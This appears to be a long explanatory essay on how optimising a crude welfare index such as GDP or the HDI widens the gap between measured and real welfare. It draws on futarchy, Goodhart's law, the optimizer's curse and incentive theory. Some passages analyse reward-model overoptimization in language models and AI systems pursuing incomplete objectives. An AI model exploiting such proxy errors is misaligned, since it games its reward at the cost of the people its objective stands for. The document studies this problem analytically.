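# How optimising a crude measure of welfare widens the gap between measured and real welfare

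## Measured welfare, real welfare and the error between them

A welfare index is a single number that stands in for how well off a population is. Economists often use gross domestic product (GDP) per person, although statisticians designed it to measure output. Others include the Human Development Index and the average answer to a survey question about life satisfaction. Governments and economists use such numbers to compare countries and to argue for policies. A government that picks policies by their effect on the index can raise it either by making people better off or by enlarging the error in the index. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described this problem as a difficulty for his own proposal to let betting markets choose policies, but it arises wherever officials act on a welfare number.

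A little notation keeps the two ways apart. Let V be real welfare, meaning how well off people actually are. Let W be measured welfare, the value of the official index. The measurement error e is the difference between them, so that

W = V + e

and e is positive when the index overstates welfare. This is true by definition, provided that V and W are on the same scale, and it assumes nothing about how large e is or where it comes from.

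For choosing policies, levels matter less than changes. Write Δ for the difference a policy makes compared with leaving things alone:

ΔW = ΔV + Δe

An index that overstates welfare by ten points under every policy still ranks the policies correctly, because the ten points cancel. The harm comes from errors that differ between policies. Suppose a tax reform would raise real welfare by 3 points and leave the error unchanged, while a building programme would lower real welfare by 1 point and raise the error by 5. The index would rise by 3 points under the tax reform and by 4 under the building programme. A government that follows the index would therefore choose the building programme, which would leave people worse off while the official figures showed an improvement.

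### What the usual measures record

Equitable Growth's *Looking beyond GDP when measuring welfare* briefly defines GDP as the value of all final goods and services a country produces in one year. "Final" means that statisticians don't count a baker's flour once as flour and again as bread. GDP leaves out leisure, length of life, the division of income between rich and poor, and unpaid work such as looking after one's own children. If everyone worked longer hours at the same hourly output, GDP would rise even if people would have preferred the free time.

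The Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes, is broader. UNDP's *Technical Notes* (2025) define it as the geometric mean of three component indices, each rescaled to a common range:

HDI = (health × knowledge × living standard)^(1/3)

The health measure is life expectancy at birth. The knowledge measure combines the years of schooling that children can expect with the years adults have completed. The living standard measure is gross national income per person, which is similar to GDP per person but counts residents' income instead of output within the country's borders.

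The HDI and income can rank the same country very differently. In UNDP's *Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025), Brunei and Kazakhstan have the same HDI, 0.837, although income per person is about $75,800 in Brunei and about $31,000 in Kazakhstan. Life expectancy differs by less than a year, but the average adult has 12.5 years of schooling in Kazakhstan and 9.3 in Brunei. Brunei ranks ninth in the world by income and sixtieth by HDI. At least one of those ranks, and possibly both, must be wrong as a measure of how well off Brunei's people are.

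Surveys of life satisfaction let people judge their own lives. The best-known ranking, in the World Happiness Report, uses one question from the Gallup World Poll, the Cantril ladder. Our World in Data's *Self-reported life satisfaction* explains that interviewers ask people to picture a ladder on which 10 is the best possible life for them and 0 the worst, and to say where they stand now. Gallup typically asks more than 100,000 people in over 140 countries each year, and the published score averages three years of answers. No committee has to choose variables or weights, as UNDP does for the HDI. But the score still depends on how each respondent interprets the scale and on which question they are asked, since the ladder ranks countries differently from the equally common question about how satisfied people are with their lives.

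Philosophers disagree about what V consists of. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. Desire theorists hold that it goes well when people get what they want, or would want if better informed. Objective-list theorists hold that things such as knowledge, friendship and health are also good for people, whether or not they enjoy or want them. A welfare measure for a whole nation also needs a rule for combining individuals' welfare, such as a plain total or one that gives extra weight to the worst off. The size of e depends on these choices. If a government kept its citizens content with a harmless drug, a hedonist might find very little error in a high happiness score, while an objective-list theorist might find a great deal. The problem Hanson raised remains under all these theories, because no official index matches V under any of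 them.

### Futarchy and the problem Hanson saw in it

In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, Hanson (2013) proposes futarchy, a form of government in which voters decide what they want and speculators bet on which policies would achieve it. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and oversee its calculation after the fact. For each proposed law, speculators would bet on the future value of that measure in two markets, one where bets are called off if the law fails and one where they are called off if it passes. The prices would estimate national welfare with and without the law, and the proposal would become law if the estimate with it was clearly higher. The attraction is that people who know little about a policy's effects lose money and stop betting, so prices come to reflect what informed people know. In *Futarchy*, a short manifesto, Hanson suggests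 that GDP "may be good enough" to begin with, and that representatives could improve on it by including happiness, inequality, health, leisure and the environment.

A speculator in such a market earns money by predicting W, not V. Laws therefore pass when they raise W, whether they do so by raising V or e. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, the working-paper version of the proposal, Hanson writes that speculators would raise measured welfare partly by raising its positive error. According to Hanson, a crude measure does more harm when policies can more easily move the errors "in a consistent direction". Hanson adds that firms manage similar problems when they pay people for measured performance, and that any government that learns from crude welfare statistics runs the same risk.

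The phrase about a consistent direction carries most of the weight here. Part of e is chance. Gallup interviews a sample of each population, and a different sample would have produced a slightly different average. No minister can arrange for that luck to fall the right way. In futarchy this kind of error largely drops out, because speculators bet on expected values, that is, on averages over what might happen:

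E[W | policy] = E[V | policy] + E[e | policy]

If the expected error is the same under every policy, accurate prices rank the policies by expected real welfare, however noisy the index is.

Policy can push some errors upwards. Suppose two neighbours, who each look after their own children, swap and pay each other for the work. GDP rises by the two wages, but the children get roughly the same care as before. A subsidy that draws parents into such swaps raises measured welfare each time, and anyone who knows how statisticians compile GDP can predict this. The subsidy is a lever, meaning anything policy can change that moves W, V or both. The index has an exploitable gap where available levers can push the error upwards reliably and with few resources.

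Better forecasting does not prevent such a gap. Speculators who predict W accurately must also predict its error accurately, so a well-informed market would pass the childcare subsidy more readily than a badly informed one. The risk also depends heavily on optimisation pressure, meaning how many options a government searches and how much it stakes on the score. A system that invites proposals from the whole country and enacts whatever scores well is much more likely to encounter the gap than a ministry that compares three options, which may never do so.

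### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

Central bankers met a version of this problem in the 1970s. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, had the job of finding out whether the demand for money in Britain, meaning how much money people and firms hold, had a predictable relationship with incomes and interest rates. The results, published in 1970, pointed to a fairly stable relationship, both for M1, a narrow measure of money, and for sterling M3, a broad measure that includes interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred sterling M3 as its main gauge of monetary conditions. It also used the findings to argue for ending direct limits on bank lending, since changes in interest rates should be enough to control money growth if the relationship was stable. The limits were lifted in 1971.

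Sterling M3 then grew much faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could explain. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the relationship broke down "within a couple of years of being estimated". He puts much of the blame on the reform itself, whereas critics blamed lax monetary policy. Banks, now free to compete, bid so hard for large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money back. These deposits increased sterling M3 without financing any spending. The relationship for M1 remained stable. Similar relationships failed in most developed countries in those years, and the worst failure was almost always in the measure of money that the central bank had chosen to watch.

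In a footnote to a paper for a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference, Goodhart joked that a regularity in past statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The paper, republished as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), is about the troubled results of the 1971 reform, and Goodhart never meant the line as a theory. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account of the phrase, calls it a throwaway remark based on limited observation.

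The same account also gives a reason to be cautious about the evidence. Each central bank had picked the measure of money whose link to incomes had looked most stable until then. Some of that stability was presumably luck that was unlikely to last, so the chosen measure's link to incomes would probably have weakened more than the others' even if nobody had tried to control anything. It is hard to say how much of the breakdown came from control and how much from this kind of selection. The deposits that went round in a circle are better evidence that control played a part, because there one can see the mechanism.

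"Pressure" is the key word in Goodhart's sentence, as The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) noticed. The magazine joked that sterling M3 would doubtless become "as good as gold" because the Chancellor had just given it a target so ludicrous that everyone would ignore it.

The version of Goodhart's law that most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), on the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is catchier than Goodhart's original and makes a stronger claim, since he described only a tendency. His wording is more useful for welfare policy because it lets us ask how far the regularity between W and V weakens, and under how much pressure, without assuming that it vanishes as soon as a government sets a target.

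Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, had independently reached a similar conclusion, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits him with reaching it first. According to Campbell's law, the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely the indicator will be to corrupt "the social processes it is intended to monitor". Corrupting the indicator raises e, while corrupting the process lowers V, and a single policy can do both. One of Campbell's examples was Chicago, where people distrusted the vote count despite elaborate precautions but trusted the census, which had few. He thought this was because votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while census figures had not until recently.

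### Four routes to a larger error

"Goodhart's law" has since become a label for several different things. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal. With W as the proxy and V as the goal, they are:

- Regressional: picking the option with the highest W favours options with high V, but also options whose e happens to be high.
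- Extremal: pushing W far beyond its usual range leads into conditions where the old relationship between W and V no longer holds.
- Causal: a government intervenes on W itself, or on something that used to connect it with V, and W moves without V.
- Adversarial: other people with aims of their own, such as local officials or firms, change what they do because of how the government uses W.

The routes often occur together. In the British case, choosing the best-looking measure of money was regressional, the 1971 reform was causal, and the borrowers who redeposited their loans added an adversarial element. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional route as unavoidable for any inexact measure. The other three depend on the facts of the case, such as which interventions are possible and who stands to gain from them.

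### What a close correlation does not settle

Countries with high GDP do seem to be better places to live, even though GDP may leave a lot out. Hanson relies on this when suggesting GDP as a first welfare measure. He argues that travellers can hardly avoid this impression, and that after the fact it is not so hard to tell rich, satisfied nations from poor, miserable ones.

Jones and Klenow (2016), in *Beyond GDP?*, compared GDP per person with a measure of welfare built from consumption, leisure, mortality and inequality. A country's score is roughly the fraction of American consumption that would leave someone indifferent between living as a random American on that fraction and living as a random person in that country. The two measures have a correlation of 0.98, but in thirteen countries with detailed household data, the median difference between them was about 35 percent. Western Europe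 had about 67 percent of American income per person but about 85 percent of American welfare, because Europeans live longer, work less and have more equal incomes. Many developing countries were further behind the United States in welfare than in income. The broader measure also measures V with error, so these gaps are only a rough guide to the error in GDP.

How can the correlation be so high when the gaps are so wide? Because countries differ enormously in how well off they are. If V and e are independent, the correlation between W and V is

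sd(V) / √(sd(V)² + sd(e)²)

where sd is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Set the spread of real welfare across countries at 1. A correlation of 0.98 then allows the error a spread of about 0.2, which is small beside the distance between Norway and Malawi.

An index that is excellent at distinguishing rich countries from poor ones can be mediocre at distinguishing good bills from bad ones, because the error isn't small compared with the difference in welfare between two versions of a housing bill. Suppose a government's options differ in real welfare with a spread of only 0.02. Suppose also that most of the country's error is common to all the options and cancels, which leaves a spread in e of 0.04, a fifth of the figure across countries. The correlation between W and V across the options is then about 0.45. These numbers are invented, but nothing in the cross-country data rules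 them out.

Even 0.45 would describe a set of options that nobody had yet searched for high scores. The countries in Jones and Klenow's data reached their present GDP under governments that wanted growth along with many other things, and that mostly left the odder ways of raising GDP alone. Past data cannot show the effects of methods that nobody has used. Where no parents swap children for pay, the childcare gap does not weaken the correlation between GDP and welfare, and it won't until somebody offers the subsidy. Goodhart's estimates had the same limitation. British banks had worked under direct credit controls more or less continuously since 1939, so the data behind the 1970 results came from years in which banks could not compete for deposits as they did after 1971. Even careful analysis of those data could not have shown what borrowers would do once the controls were gone.

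## How choosing the highest-scoring policy selects for error

Suppose nobody falsifies figures or designs policies to raise the index. Ministries, parties and campaigners propose whatever they think best, analysts estimate how each proposal would change the index, and the government enacts the one with the highest score. The index will still tend to overrate the winner more than the average proposal, because winners usually score highest partly on merit and partly through error in their favour. This is the regressional effect that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, and deliberate gaming adds to it.

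Chance determines which proposals people make, but a given proposal's error may be perfectly predictable, as it is when parents pay each other to look after their children. Accurate betting markets therefore do not remove the problem. Any mistakes analysts make in forecasting the index add to e and have the same effect.

### How much of a high score is real

Measure everything from the average proposal, so that V, e and W all average zero. Suppose that V and e both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) across proposals. Suppose also that they are independent, meaning that knowing how good a proposal is tells you nothing about how far the index misjudges it. Then the expected real gain from a proposal that scores W is

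E[V | W] = k × W, where k = var(V) / (var(V) + var(e))

and var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The rest of the score, (1 − k) × W, is error.

The proof uses V − kW, the real gain minus a fraction k of the score. Because V and e are independent, the covariance of V − kW with W is var(V) − k × (var(V) + var(e)), which is zero for the k above. Jointly normal quantities with zero covariance are independent, so V − kW has the same average at every score. That average is zero, so V averages kW among proposals that score W. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves a slightly more general version, in which the formula holds approximately for non-normal errors, provided V is normal and the errors are small.

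The winner's score depends on how many proposals the government compares. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 10,000 lies 3.85 above it. With the standard deviation of V set at 1, this gives:

| sd(e) | Policies compared | Winner's score (W) | Real gain (V) | Error (e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
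| 0.5 | 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 6.9 |

With the better index, the best of 100 policies scores about 2.8, of which 2.24 is real. The cruder index's error varies twice as much as real welfare does, the same proportions as in the housing bills with a correlation of 0.45. With this index, the winning score doubles to about 5.6, but the real gain halves to about 1.12. A government that judged its record by its own index would conclude that the cruder one had worked better.

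Using the crude index to search 10,000 policies instead of 100 does help people, raising the real gain by 0.6, but it raises the error by 2.4. Both grow slowly because the winning score rises roughly with √(2 ln N), where N is the number of policies. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies the same model to AI benchmarks and calls the error "pure gaming", which is misleading because the error grows this way even if nobody games anything.

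### The optimizer's curse

In decision analysis, *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that if you estimate the value of several options without bias and pick the one with the highest estimate, you should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. Each estimate is right on average, but picking the highest favours estimates that are too high.

Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three options of equal value and estimates with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then overstates the option's value by 0.85 on average. The overstatement shrinks as the options move further apart in value, because the best option is more likely to have the highest estimate. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) puts the average overstatement at 0.54 when neighbouring options differ by 1, and at 0.21 when they differ by 2. The best option has the highest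 estimate 73 percent of the time in the first case and 92 percent in the second. The original paper gave average overstatements of 0.22 and 0.05 because of a mistake in the simulation, so the problem persists between unequal options a good deal more than it first appeared to. A government that compares near-identical versions of one bill is close to the case of equal options.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse lies in an over-optimistic estimate of the chosen option, and that the choice itself may still be sensible. In the normal model above, the highest-scoring policy is the best bet.

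But over-optimism can still lead to bad decisions when the government weighs the score against something else. Suppose the reform that scores 8.6 has a cost equivalent to 3 units of welfare, which the treasury counts separately. The reform appears to leave people 5.6 units better off after that cost, but its real gain is only 1.7, so it leaves them 1.3 units worse off.

The choice also goes wrong when the index measures some policies more accurately than others. Suppose a road scheme scores 3 and a school reform scores 5, and errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for road schemes of this kind and 2 for school reforms of this kind. The government picks the school reform because it scores higher. But if real gains vary equally for both kinds of policy, the formula gives an expected real gain of 2.4 for the road and 1.0 for the school reform. Comparing raw scores favours the policies that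 the index measures least accurately, which is why Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking the estimates before comparing them.

A firm that picks the project with the highest forecast profit eventually sees the actual profit and is disappointed. Smith and Winkler suggest that such disappointments may be one reason why executives distrust their analysts. But a government that picks policies by their effect on GDP also judges the results by GDP, which still contains the same error. If analysts forecast the index correctly, nobody is disappointed, because the reform they expected to score 8.6 officially scores 8.6.

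### Rare policies with enormous errors

So far more search has always meant more real welfare. That conclusion depends on the normal distribution, under which enormous errors practically never happen.

Suppose that 10,000 proposals are scored with the better index from the table, whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5. One proposal is a change to company law that happens to lead a few multinational firms to register their patents in the country. Their worldwide profits now count towards GDP, although the money goes to shareholders abroad, and this adds 40 to the proposal's error. The proposal is otherwise typical, with an expected real gain of zero.

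A government that looks at 100 proposals picked at random will miss the company law 99 times in 100, and its expected real gain is about 2.2. A government that looks at all 10,000 is certain to find the company law and enact it, so its expected real gain is zero, no better than if it had chosen a proposal at random. The problem is hard to detect from the correlation between W and V across all 10,000 proposals, because the company law lowers it only from 0.89 to 0.84. A statistician who audited 100 random proposals would most likely see no drop.

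The important factor here is the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. This happens extremely fast in a normal distribution and much more slowly in a power law, where an error ten times as large might be a thousand times rarer, whatever size you start from.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out what difference the tail makes. They write M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy. Since ξ is M − G, it has the same sign as e. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, use the same convention in their results, although one line of their set-up reverses it.

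El-Mhamdi and Hoang keep only the policies whose scores fall in some top fraction α, such as the top 1 percent, and ask how W and V correlate within that group as α shrinks. They speak of a weak Goodhart's law if the correlation falls to around zero, so that further selection is useless. The law is strong if the correlation becomes negative, and infinite if the expected value of V among the selected policies falls without limit. For independent V and e, they prove the following:

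- If both are normal, the correlation tends to zero, but extremely slowly.
- If V has a ceiling and e follows a power law, the correlation becomes negative once selection is tight enough.
- If both follow power laws, the thicker tail decides. When V has the thicker tail, the correlation tends to 1. When e does, the correlation turns negative.

In the normal case, the crude index from the table has a correlation with V of 0.45 across all policies, about 0.15 within the top 1 percent and about 0.11 within the top 0.01 percent. The index barely distinguishes between the leading policies, yet V keeps rising as the selection threshold rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome "benign".

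An example shows why a power law would make the correlation negative. Suppose a policy must score at least 10 to qualify, and no policy can do more real good than 1. A useless policy needs an error of at least 10 to qualify, while an excellent one needs at least 9. Under a power law, errors above a high threshold exceed it on average by an amount proportional to the threshold, say half of it. Useless policies that qualify therefore have an average error of 15 and an average score of 15, while excellent ones have an average error of 13.5 and an average score of 14.5. Excellent policies still qualify slightly more often, but among the policies that qualify, the useless ones tend to score higher.

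As the bar rises in this case, the expected value of V first climbs, then drops sharply and returns to what it would be without selection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the same end point for a wide class of thick-tailed errors, provided that V has a sufficiently thinner tail. They also show that if the error has a thin enough tail and V has no ceiling, the expected value of V instead grows without limit. Intuitively, when the sum of two thick-tailed quantities is huge, usually only one of them is extreme. If only the error can be extreme, we can infer from a huge score that the error is huge, but almost nothing about V.

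When errors follow a power law and the goal has a ceiling, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective a government can be before further selection becomes counterproductive. The limit is the top fraction α = √(1/ρ² − 1) of policies by score, where ρ is the correlation between score and goal before any selection. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is the top 48 percent, and with 0.99 it is the top 14 percent. Selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Jones and Klenow found a correlation of 0.98 between GDP and their broader welfare measure, which would allow a government to select only the top 20 percent if the errors were of this kind.

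That condition may well not hold. In another of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, V also follows a power law, though one with a thinner tail than the error's, and the harm begins only around the top one in four million. If a few policies, such as a vaccination campaign, do vastly more good than the rest, and the index's error is never as large, then choosing the highest-scoring policies works very well. The risk also depends on the index, since an average ladder score cannot exceed 10, which limits how much it can overstate welfare, whereas GDP has no upper limit.

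Maier, Maier and David (2025) note in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that these theorems cover only particular families of distributions, and that nobody can determine the error's tail in advance because this would require knowing the true goal. They treat the harmful case as a plausible default for general-purpose AI. For welfare policy this seems hasty, because not knowing the tail's shape is no evidence that the tail is thick. Not knowing does mean, however, that a good record under light selection is weak evidence about what will happen under heavy selection.

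An ordinary modelling mistake can produce an enormous error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The only mistake in the measure of satisfaction was that it gave the user's original tastes ten times their correct weight. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measured satisfaction scored 61,099, but its true satisfaction was only 986, while another version would have achieved a true satisfaction of 56,539. The simulation isn't compelling evidence about real systems, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge, but the gap arose in it without anyone trying to fool the measure.

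### When the index errs most about the worst policies

Researchers who train language models can compare a proxy with a stand-in for the true objective. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to predict which answers it would prefer. They then generated up to 60,000 answers to a question and kept the one that a smaller model rated highest. As the number of answers grew, the gold model's score for the chosen answer rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues note that independent normal errors cannot produce that fall. Kwa and colleagues examined two other models of this kind, found mostly thin tails, and suspect that the errors depend on how good the answers are. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias ran a larger version of the experiment, varying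 the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons between answers. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although the plain logarithm fitted almost as well. In their theory, the amount of search worth doing depends on how much evidence there is about the true objective, and searching further risks making the result worse. Khalaf and colleagues (2025), whose analysis is summarised in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), found that the true score does not always rise and then fall. It may instead rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall before it rises.

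If the errors e are independent of V, a better policy is always at least as likely to score highest as a worse one, so the winner is on average at least as good as a policy chosen at random. The index can do worse than random choice only if its errors are related to how good the policies are.

Even a mild relationship between the error and V can mean that, beyond some point, a higher score no longer brings a better policy. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which V is normally distributed and the index is exactly right about very good and very bad policies, but makes unbiased, normally distributed errors about middling ones. If those errors vary more than V does, nearly all the most extreme scores belong to middling policies.

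The problem is worse if the largest errors belong to the most harmful policies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the error has zero mean and the same variance at every level of V, but a slightly thicker tail for worse policies. As selection tightens, the expected V of the chosen policies falls without limit. An auditor who compared the mean and variance of the error for good and bad policies would find no difference.

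Majka and El-Mhamdi study a case in which V cannot fall below zero and low values of V go with large errors. The expected value of V among the top scorers then falls towards zero, the worst possible outcome, which they call a strong Goodhart's law. (El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" for a negative correlation, a less drastic condition.) V falls faster when the error has a thinner tail, so it would be wrong to worry only about thick tails here. With thin tails, an enormous error is very unlikely unless V is extremely low, so a policy with an enormous score is likely to be even worse than it would be with thick tails.

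In fact the harm needs no thick tails at all. Let V and e be normal with covariance c. The fraction of the score that is real then becomes

(var(V) + c) / (var(V) + var(e) + 2c)

which reduces to k when c is zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi derive this fraction for the case where V varies more than e, and they conclude that V keeps rising with the score. Their condition does a lot of work. If V varies more than e, c can never be negative enough to make the fraction negative. If e varies more, it can.

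If the crude index again has a variance of 1 for V and 4 for e, and c is −1.5, the fraction is −0.25. Each extra point on the index therefore comes with an expected loss of a quarter of a point in real welfare. The highest-scoring of 100 policies scores about 3.5 and on average leaves people 0.9 points worse off than the average policy would. The highest-scoring of 10,000 scores about 5.4 and leaves them 1.4 points worse off.

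GDP would behave like this on some proposals. For example, where people already work longer than they would like, the reforms that lengthen working hours the most do the most harm. GDP also overstates the benefits of these reforms the most, because it leaves out leisure.

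## How policy shifts resources towards what the index counts

Besides choosing between finished proposals, governments decide how much money and staff each activity gets. A government that follows an index will move both towards activities that raise it, though the activities that lose out may do people just as much good. Economists have studied the same problem in firms that pay staff by measured results.

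### Paying for the measurable part of a job

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) begin *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* with a dispute about paying American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speaking. Both sides could be right, because a bonus for one task rewards extra work on it but also means that teachers forgo pay when they spend time on other tasks.

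Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stark version of the opponents' case, using a builder who is remodelling someone's home. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not how much care the builder takes. The model assumes that:

- an hour costs the builder the same effort whether it goes into speed or care;
- the builder will put in some hours without a bonus, and doesn't mind how they are split;
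- a job done with no care at all is worthless to the owner.

Under a fixed wage, the owner can ask for a sensible mix of speed and care, and the builder has no reason to refuse. If the owner offers even a small bonus for speed, every hour spent on care reduces the builder's bonus, so the builder works only for speed. The owner then gets a worthless job, so the best contract is a fixed wage. This holds even if the builder doesn't mind risk, whereas earlier theories had explained weak incentives by workers' dislike of uncertain pay.

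The result is so extreme because any time the builder spends on one task is taken from the other. In the more general model, the best bonus depends on how the tasks interact. Schools should pay more for test scores if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach harder ones, and pay less, or in some cases even penalise high scores, if the two compete.

Firms seem to behave roughly as this theory predicts. Fast-food franchisees, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90 percent of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a franchisee has reason to protect the restaurant's long-term value, but a manager with a large sales bonus might let it run down. This evidence is indirect because it shows how firms pay people, not how much neglect a bonus would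 have caused.

An employer can also give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. Chaigneau (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, instead suggests hiring managers who personally care about the poorly measured tasks and rewarding them strongly for the well-measured ones. By the same logic, a government that wanted to reward departments for GDP might put them under ministers who care about what GDP measures poorly.

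### A fixed budget and the goods an index omits

A finance ministry has less room than the builder, who has some hours to give away. Suppose a ministry divides £100 million between hospitals, which lengthen lives, and home care, which makes disabled people's lives easier without lengthening them. The index uses life expectancy, so only hospitals raise it. If x million goes to hospitals and y million to home care, let

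V = √x + √y  and  W = √x

The square roots mean that each extra million does less good than the one before.

| Hospitals (x) | Home care (y) | Index (W) | Real welfare (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

If the ministry has been neglecting hospitals, following the index helps people at first. Beyond the even split, each million the ministry moves from home care to hospitals does more harm than good, but the index keeps rising. The error W − V equals −√y, so the index understates welfare as long as there is any home care. The error goes from −9.5 to zero as home care disappears, so the index is exactly right only in the bottom row, where people are worst off.

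Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that losses of this kind can be unlimited. They are concerned with AI systems that pursue an incomplete objective, but the theorem applies to anything that maximises an incomplete score. In terms of a government and its index, the assumptions are:

- People are better off with more of each good.
- All the goods draw on a shared resource, so that once nothing is going to waste, more of one means less of another.
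- The index rises with every good it counts, and omits at least one.
- The government eventually pushes the index as high as it can go.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. More exactly, for any level of welfare, the feasible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set.

For any level of welfare, however low, maximising the index leaves people at or below it if an omitted good can fall far enough.

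The proof starts with the state that has the highest index among all feasible states where welfare is at least at the chosen level. Cutting the omitted good slightly and spending the freed resources on a good that the index counts raises the index further. The highest possible index must therefore occur where welfare is below the chosen level, and a government that maximises the index will end up there.

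In the table, the loss stops at V = 10 because spending on home care cannot fall below zero and people can survive without it. For clean drinking water, which people cannot survive without, V = ln x + ln y would be a closer model. The loss would then have no limit, because ln y falls without bound as y approaches zero.

Some of these assumptions fit real governments badly. Few governments try to raise a single number as far as possible. Laws and courts keep many services above a minimum, and when the state cuts home care, relatives take over some of the work. Many governments also waste enough resources that they could improve the goods an index counts without taking anything from the goods it leaves out. The theorem also doesn't show how soon the harm begins.

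Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the index counts the goods that currently benefit people most per unit of resource, and the government wastes nothing, then small increases in the index make people better off. In the table, those goods are hospitals in the top row and home care in the third.

The HDI omits nature, among other things. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) introduces a separate Nature Relationship Index for 152 countries and territories. Scores on this index are almost the same for countries with a low HDI (0.62) and countries with a very high HDI (0.61). If countries had achieved a high HDI by sacrificing what the new index measures, the gap would probably be larger. The small gap is only weak evidence against such a sacrifice, though, because the two groups have different strengths and their governments were pursuing many aims besides the HDI.

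### How much weight an index deserves

The ministry in the table based every decision on the index. A government could instead give the index limited weight, and a model by the economist George Baker helps show how much. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by how much they distort effort and how much risk they impose on the person being paid. The version below leaves out risk.

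A department chooses amounts a = (a₁, a₂, a₃) of three actions. Let f list the real value of one unit of each action, in units of welfare, and let g list the effect of one unit on the index. The total real value is then f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + f₃a₃, and the index rises by g·a. Carrying out the actions also lowers welfare by ½|a|², half the sum of the squares of the amounts, so each further unit of an action lowers welfare by more than the last.

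The government credits the department with b units for every point on the index. The department therefore maximises b(g·a) − ½|a|², and setting the derivative to zero gives

a = bg

In other words, the department does most of whatever raises the index most, whether or not it helps anyone. The net real gain is the real value of these actions minus their cost:

b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2

Suppose the index is GDP and the department can take three actions. Repairing roads raises real welfare and the index equally. Cleaning the air raises only real welfare. Subsidising parents to look after each other's children for pay raises only the index, by twice as much as road repairs do. Then f = (1, 1, 0) and g = (1, 0, 2), so f·g = 1 and |g|² = 5.

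| Policy | Actions | Index gain | Real value | Cost | Net real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight, b = 1 | (1, 0, 2) | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| b = 0.4 | (0.4, 0, 0.8) | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Best weight, b = 0.2 | (0.2, 0, 0.4) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pursuing V directly | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In this case, giving the index any weight above 0.4 does more harm than ignoring it. That includes full weight, which treats a point on the index as a full point of real welfare. The best weight is 0.2, which does people a tenth as much good as the government could do if it could reward V itself. Yet the index rises by one point under both policies.

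The best weight and the gain it brings depend on the angle θ between the lists f and g when we draw them as arrows:

best b = (|f| / |g|) × cos θ

share of the ideal gain = cos² θ

The first factor in the best weight, |f|/|g|, only adjusts for scale. If statisticians doubled every number in g, the government could halve b and get the same result. But no choice of b can correct the angle, which measures how far departments' mixture of actions under the index is from the best mixture. In the example the angle is about 72 degrees. At zero degrees the index works as well as real welfare, at 60 degrees it achieves a quarter of the ideal gain, and at 90 degrees it is useless. Beyond 90 degrees, any positive weight makes people worse off.

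Without the childcare subsidy, optimising the index would achieve half of the ideal gain, and the other half would be lost because the index omits clean air. The subsidy then removes four fifths of the remaining gain. In this example, the subsidy, which has no real value, reduces the gain by a larger proportion than the omission does, though this depends on how strongly the subsidy moves the index.

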